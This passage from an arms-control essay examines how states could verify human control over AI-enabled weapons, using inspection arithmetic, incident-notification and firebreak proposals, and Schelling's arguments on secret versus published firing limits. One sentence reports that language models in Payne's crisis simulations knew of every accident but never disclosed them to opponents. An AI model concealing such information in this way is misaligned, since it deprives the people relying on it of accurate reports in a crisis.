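Talks on other autonomous weapons have gone a little further. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that a large majority backed a General Assembly resolution in October 2026. On 21 November, states meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules, and that a proposal by seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, to open negotiations on a rulebook had failed. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, so any accord is unlikely to cover nuclear launch systems. They also require consensus, so a single government can block an accord. An accord could still matter for nuclear crises if it covered the drones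 and air defences that might start one.

### Why a promise of human control is hard to check

Software is harder for rivals to verify than missile silos, because satellites cannot photograph it and its owner can replace it in minutes, whereas a new silo takes months or years to build. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, accepts that outsiders will always be somewhat unsure how autonomous a system is, because they cannot observe its autonomy directly. Partly for this reason, Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that governments limit themselves instead of relying on international agreements. Such limits can make a system safer, but a rival that cannot see them has no reason to lower its estimate of the danger.

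Suppose a state has 40 missile launchers near a border, all running the same learned software. The software tracks aircraft and recommends when to fire, and a switch on each launcher determines whether an officer has to approve firing. The state promises to leave every switch at "approval required" and invites its rival's inspectors for a day. The inspectors can take a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code calculated from the program that changes if anyone alters it, but they can't read the software itself.

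| The owner's claim | What the inspectors could confirm | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| An officer must approve every launch | With the switch at "approval required", a simulated incursion led to a recommendation but no launch | Where the switch will be the next day |
| All launchers run the same software | The fingerprints match on the launchers they checked | Whether the owner will install something else after they leave |
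| Officers check each recommendation | Officers rejected several false alarms during the visit | Whether frightened officers would do so in a crisis |
| The software reacts only to incursions | It reacted to simulated incursions and ignored simulated airliners | How it reacts to flights that nobody simulated |

The inspectors might also look at the wrong launchers. Suppose the owner has secretly altered four of the 40 to fire without approval, and the inspectors examine ten at random. They have about a 30 per cent chance of missing all four. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, they would have to examine 21, and finish before the owner could change the four back.

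Fingerprints are also difficult to use with learned systems because every retraining changes the fingerprint, whether the new version behaves almost identically or quite differently. If the owner retrains once a month, the rival has to either treat even harmless updates as possible violations or get used to ignoring changes.

More thorough inspection would give away more. If the rival had the software itself, it could search for flight paths that the software misreads. Horowitz adds that disclosure might help a competitor make its own AI more reliable and so more effective. Fewer false alarms would make the rival less likely to start a war by mistake, but few defence ministries would welcome a better-armed opponent.

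Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Inspectors could verify a firebreak made of hardware much more easily than one made of code. If someone has to connect a cable before a missile can launch, inspectors can see that the cable is disconnected, seal the socket, and check on their next visit whether anyone has broken the seal. A hardware firebreak would also slow a real launch, a serious drawback for a state that fears losing its missiles on the ground.

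States with that fear are the least likely to accept any such arrangement. Horowitz expects automatic triggers to appeal more to countries that doubt their forces would survive a first strike. He says automation might tempt North Korea and possibly Pakistan, although Pakistan has endorsed the principle of human control. He also thinks autocrats may prefer machines to officers who might disobey. An agreement could therefore reassure rivals about the countries that worried them least.

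Even complete proof that an officer has to turn a key would not show how the officer decides, as Podvig argued about Perimeter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) extends this argument to national leaders, who may depend on AI to understand what the enemy is doing and have too little time to question its output.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

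Some proposals avoid having to inspect software by focusing on what machines do. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after their warships had repeatedly harassed each other and sometimes collided. They agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, and their navies met every year to review incidents. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who now directs Perry World House, proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Governments would tell each other about the systems they deploy and any accidents those systems have.

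This would mainly help a rival estimate how often a system errs. If the owner reported three unintended attacks in 3,000 patrols, the rival could put the rate at about one in 1,000 instead of guessing. But incomplete reporting could do harm. In the worked model, the rival wrongly crosses the line once its estimates fall below about 71 per cent of the true risks. If the owner concealed half of its accidents and the rival assumed the reports were complete, the rival's estimates would fall below that threshold.

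Notification could also help a state that has just been hit. Horowitz points out that it is hard to show a software failure was an accident, and a government that had reported earlier failures promptly might be easier to believe. He expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, and credits the 1972 agreement with only a mild reduction in risk. India had a duty to tell Pakistan about its stray BrahMos missile without delay, but said nothing for two days.

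The 1972 rules were easier to verify than an agreement about software would be, because a captain could see whether a gun was pointing at his ship. Negotiators could keep this advantage by regulating movement, for example by requiring autonomous boats to stay two kilometres away from crewed ships. Radar could confirm that they did so, whatever software they ran. A rival still would not know what makes the boats fire, but the rule would keep crews out of many of the situations in which they might. If a boat came closer, the rival would still have to decide whether the software had failed or the owner had sent the boat deliberately.

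### Standards, markings, hotlines and reviews

Shared testing standards would also address how often a system errs. Perry World House argues that AI's commercial origin helps here, because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public. Governments could refer to them in an agreement without revealing a classified programme. A rival would then know which tests the owner had promised to run, but would learn the results only if the owner shared them. Even honest results would give the rival little information about rare failures.

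Horowitz suggests looking for an AI equivalent of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon. These locks make a weapon safer without making it more destructive, so a state loses little if its rival has them too. He admits that it is unclear what the AI equivalent would be. Any technique that reduces false alarms in a warning system probably also makes the system more effective.

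Armed forces could mark autonomous vehicles with a symbol, a coloured light or a radio code. A rival that encountered a marked vehicle would then know that such a system exists, and its pilots would know that a radio warning might get no human reply. A light could also show whether the autonomous mode was on, but the owner could change the light as easily as the mode, or leave it on as a bluff. Marking might make an aircraft more likely to be attacked, because Lin-Greenberg's research suggests that people are more willing to shoot one down if they know it has no crew.

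Hotlines do little to help rivals answer the four questions in advance. They help after something has gone wrong, when the system's owner can say whether it has switched the system off and whether people can still stop it. A caller who intended an attack could say the same things, so the call is more convincing if it includes help that an attacker would be unlikely to give. India could have told Pakistan the missile's route and speed while it was still in the air, if Indian officers had known them. Belarus gave Poland this kind of help in September 2025 when it warned of approaching drones.

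The owner also has to know that something has gone wrong and want to say so. In Payne's simulations, the language models had information about every accident but never disclosed it to their opponents.

In a national fail-safe review, a government examines how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of its own nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that campaigns for such reviews, describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic. It argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. Reviewers would now have to examine the AI that analyses intelligence or suggests targets, as well as launch systems.

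These reviews could lower the baseline risk more directly than any of the other measures. The owner learns more about false alarms and about how well its crews can stop the system, but the rival learns nothing unless the owner publishes some of the findings. After the false alarm of 1979, a summary of what had failed and what NORAD was changing would have given Brezhnev more to judge by than a bare assurance, with a modest loss of secrecy. It might also have increased his estimate of the danger by confirming that nobody could reproduce the fault.

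A favourable review could make crews less watchful. Horowitz generally wants people's trust in a machine to match its real performance, but he suggests an exception for missile warning, where operators who trust a good system slightly too little may be more likely to catch its rare mistakes.

### Whether a rival should know

Advocates of these measures assume that both sides want to avoid an unintended war and that each will behave more safely if it understands the other's systems. The worked model supports their view in the case of panic, because the rival that struck first would have waited if the owner had convinced it that the baseline risk was low.

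Schelling's theory also gives a reason to avoid too much clarity. If the owner proves that an officer must approve every launch, the rival can again doubt that the officer would do so, and the threat that leaves something to chance was meant to overcome that doubt. In the worked model, crossing the line actually adds seven points of risk, and it must add more than five to deter the rival. If reliable human control halved both the conditional and the baseline risk, and the owner proved it, crossing would add only 3.5 points and the rival would cross.

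How much deterrence is lost depends on where the danger comes from. Pauly and McDermott argue that leaders can lose control of themselves or of their commanders, and a human veto does not remove that possibility. If the machine accounted for one of the seven points that crossing adds, the remaining six would still deter the rival, but if it accounted for three, the remaining four would not. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the theory cannot settle the dispute.

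Preventing false alarms does not have the same drawback, because a fault that can occur at any time adds equally to both risks. If the owner removed half a percentage point of this risk, the totals would fall to 7.5 and 0.5 per cent, and crossing would still add seven points. An owner can therefore disclose this kind of improvement without weakening its threat.

A separate objection to clarity is that a rival will go right up to any limit it knows about. Schelling compared this to a child who is told not to go into the water and sits on the bank with his feet in it. Suppose an automated air defence fires on any aircraft that flies more than 10 kilometres across a border. The rival gains 1 for each kilometre it flies in, and loses 50 if the system shoots its aircraft down. If the owner publishes the limit, the rival flies almost 10 kilometres in. If the owner keeps it secret, and the rival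 thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 kilometres, the rival stays out, because each kilometre adds 5 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 2.5 for a gain of 1.

Secrecy works here only because the rival has a reasonable idea of the range. If an overconfident rival thought the limit was at least 15 kilometres, it would fly that far and the system would shoot down its aircraft. A secret limit is also dangerous for people who cross by mistake. If the limit were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 kilometres, a lost pilot who strayed 5 kilometres over the border would have a one-in-four chance of triggering an attack. With a published limit of 10 kilometres, the pilot would be safe if the system worked properly.

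An owner therefore does better to keep the limit secret when it faces deliberate, well-informed probing, and to publish it where aircraft often stray across the border. The case for publishing is stronger for nuclear weapons, because a single misjudgement could be catastrophic. An owner can keep the exact limit secret and still reveal that the system exists and rarely raises false alarms. Disclosing proof of human control is harder, because an officer who can stop a false alarm can also refuse to carry out the threat.

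The owner of a learned system may be unable to publish a true limit. It can announce that the system fires only beyond 10 kilometres, but the trained software may sometimes respond to an aircraft at 9. If it did so on one flight in 100, a rival that relied on the announcement and made 100 such flights would have about a 63 per cent chance of losing at least one aircraft. After a loss, the rival would probably conclude that the owner had lied.
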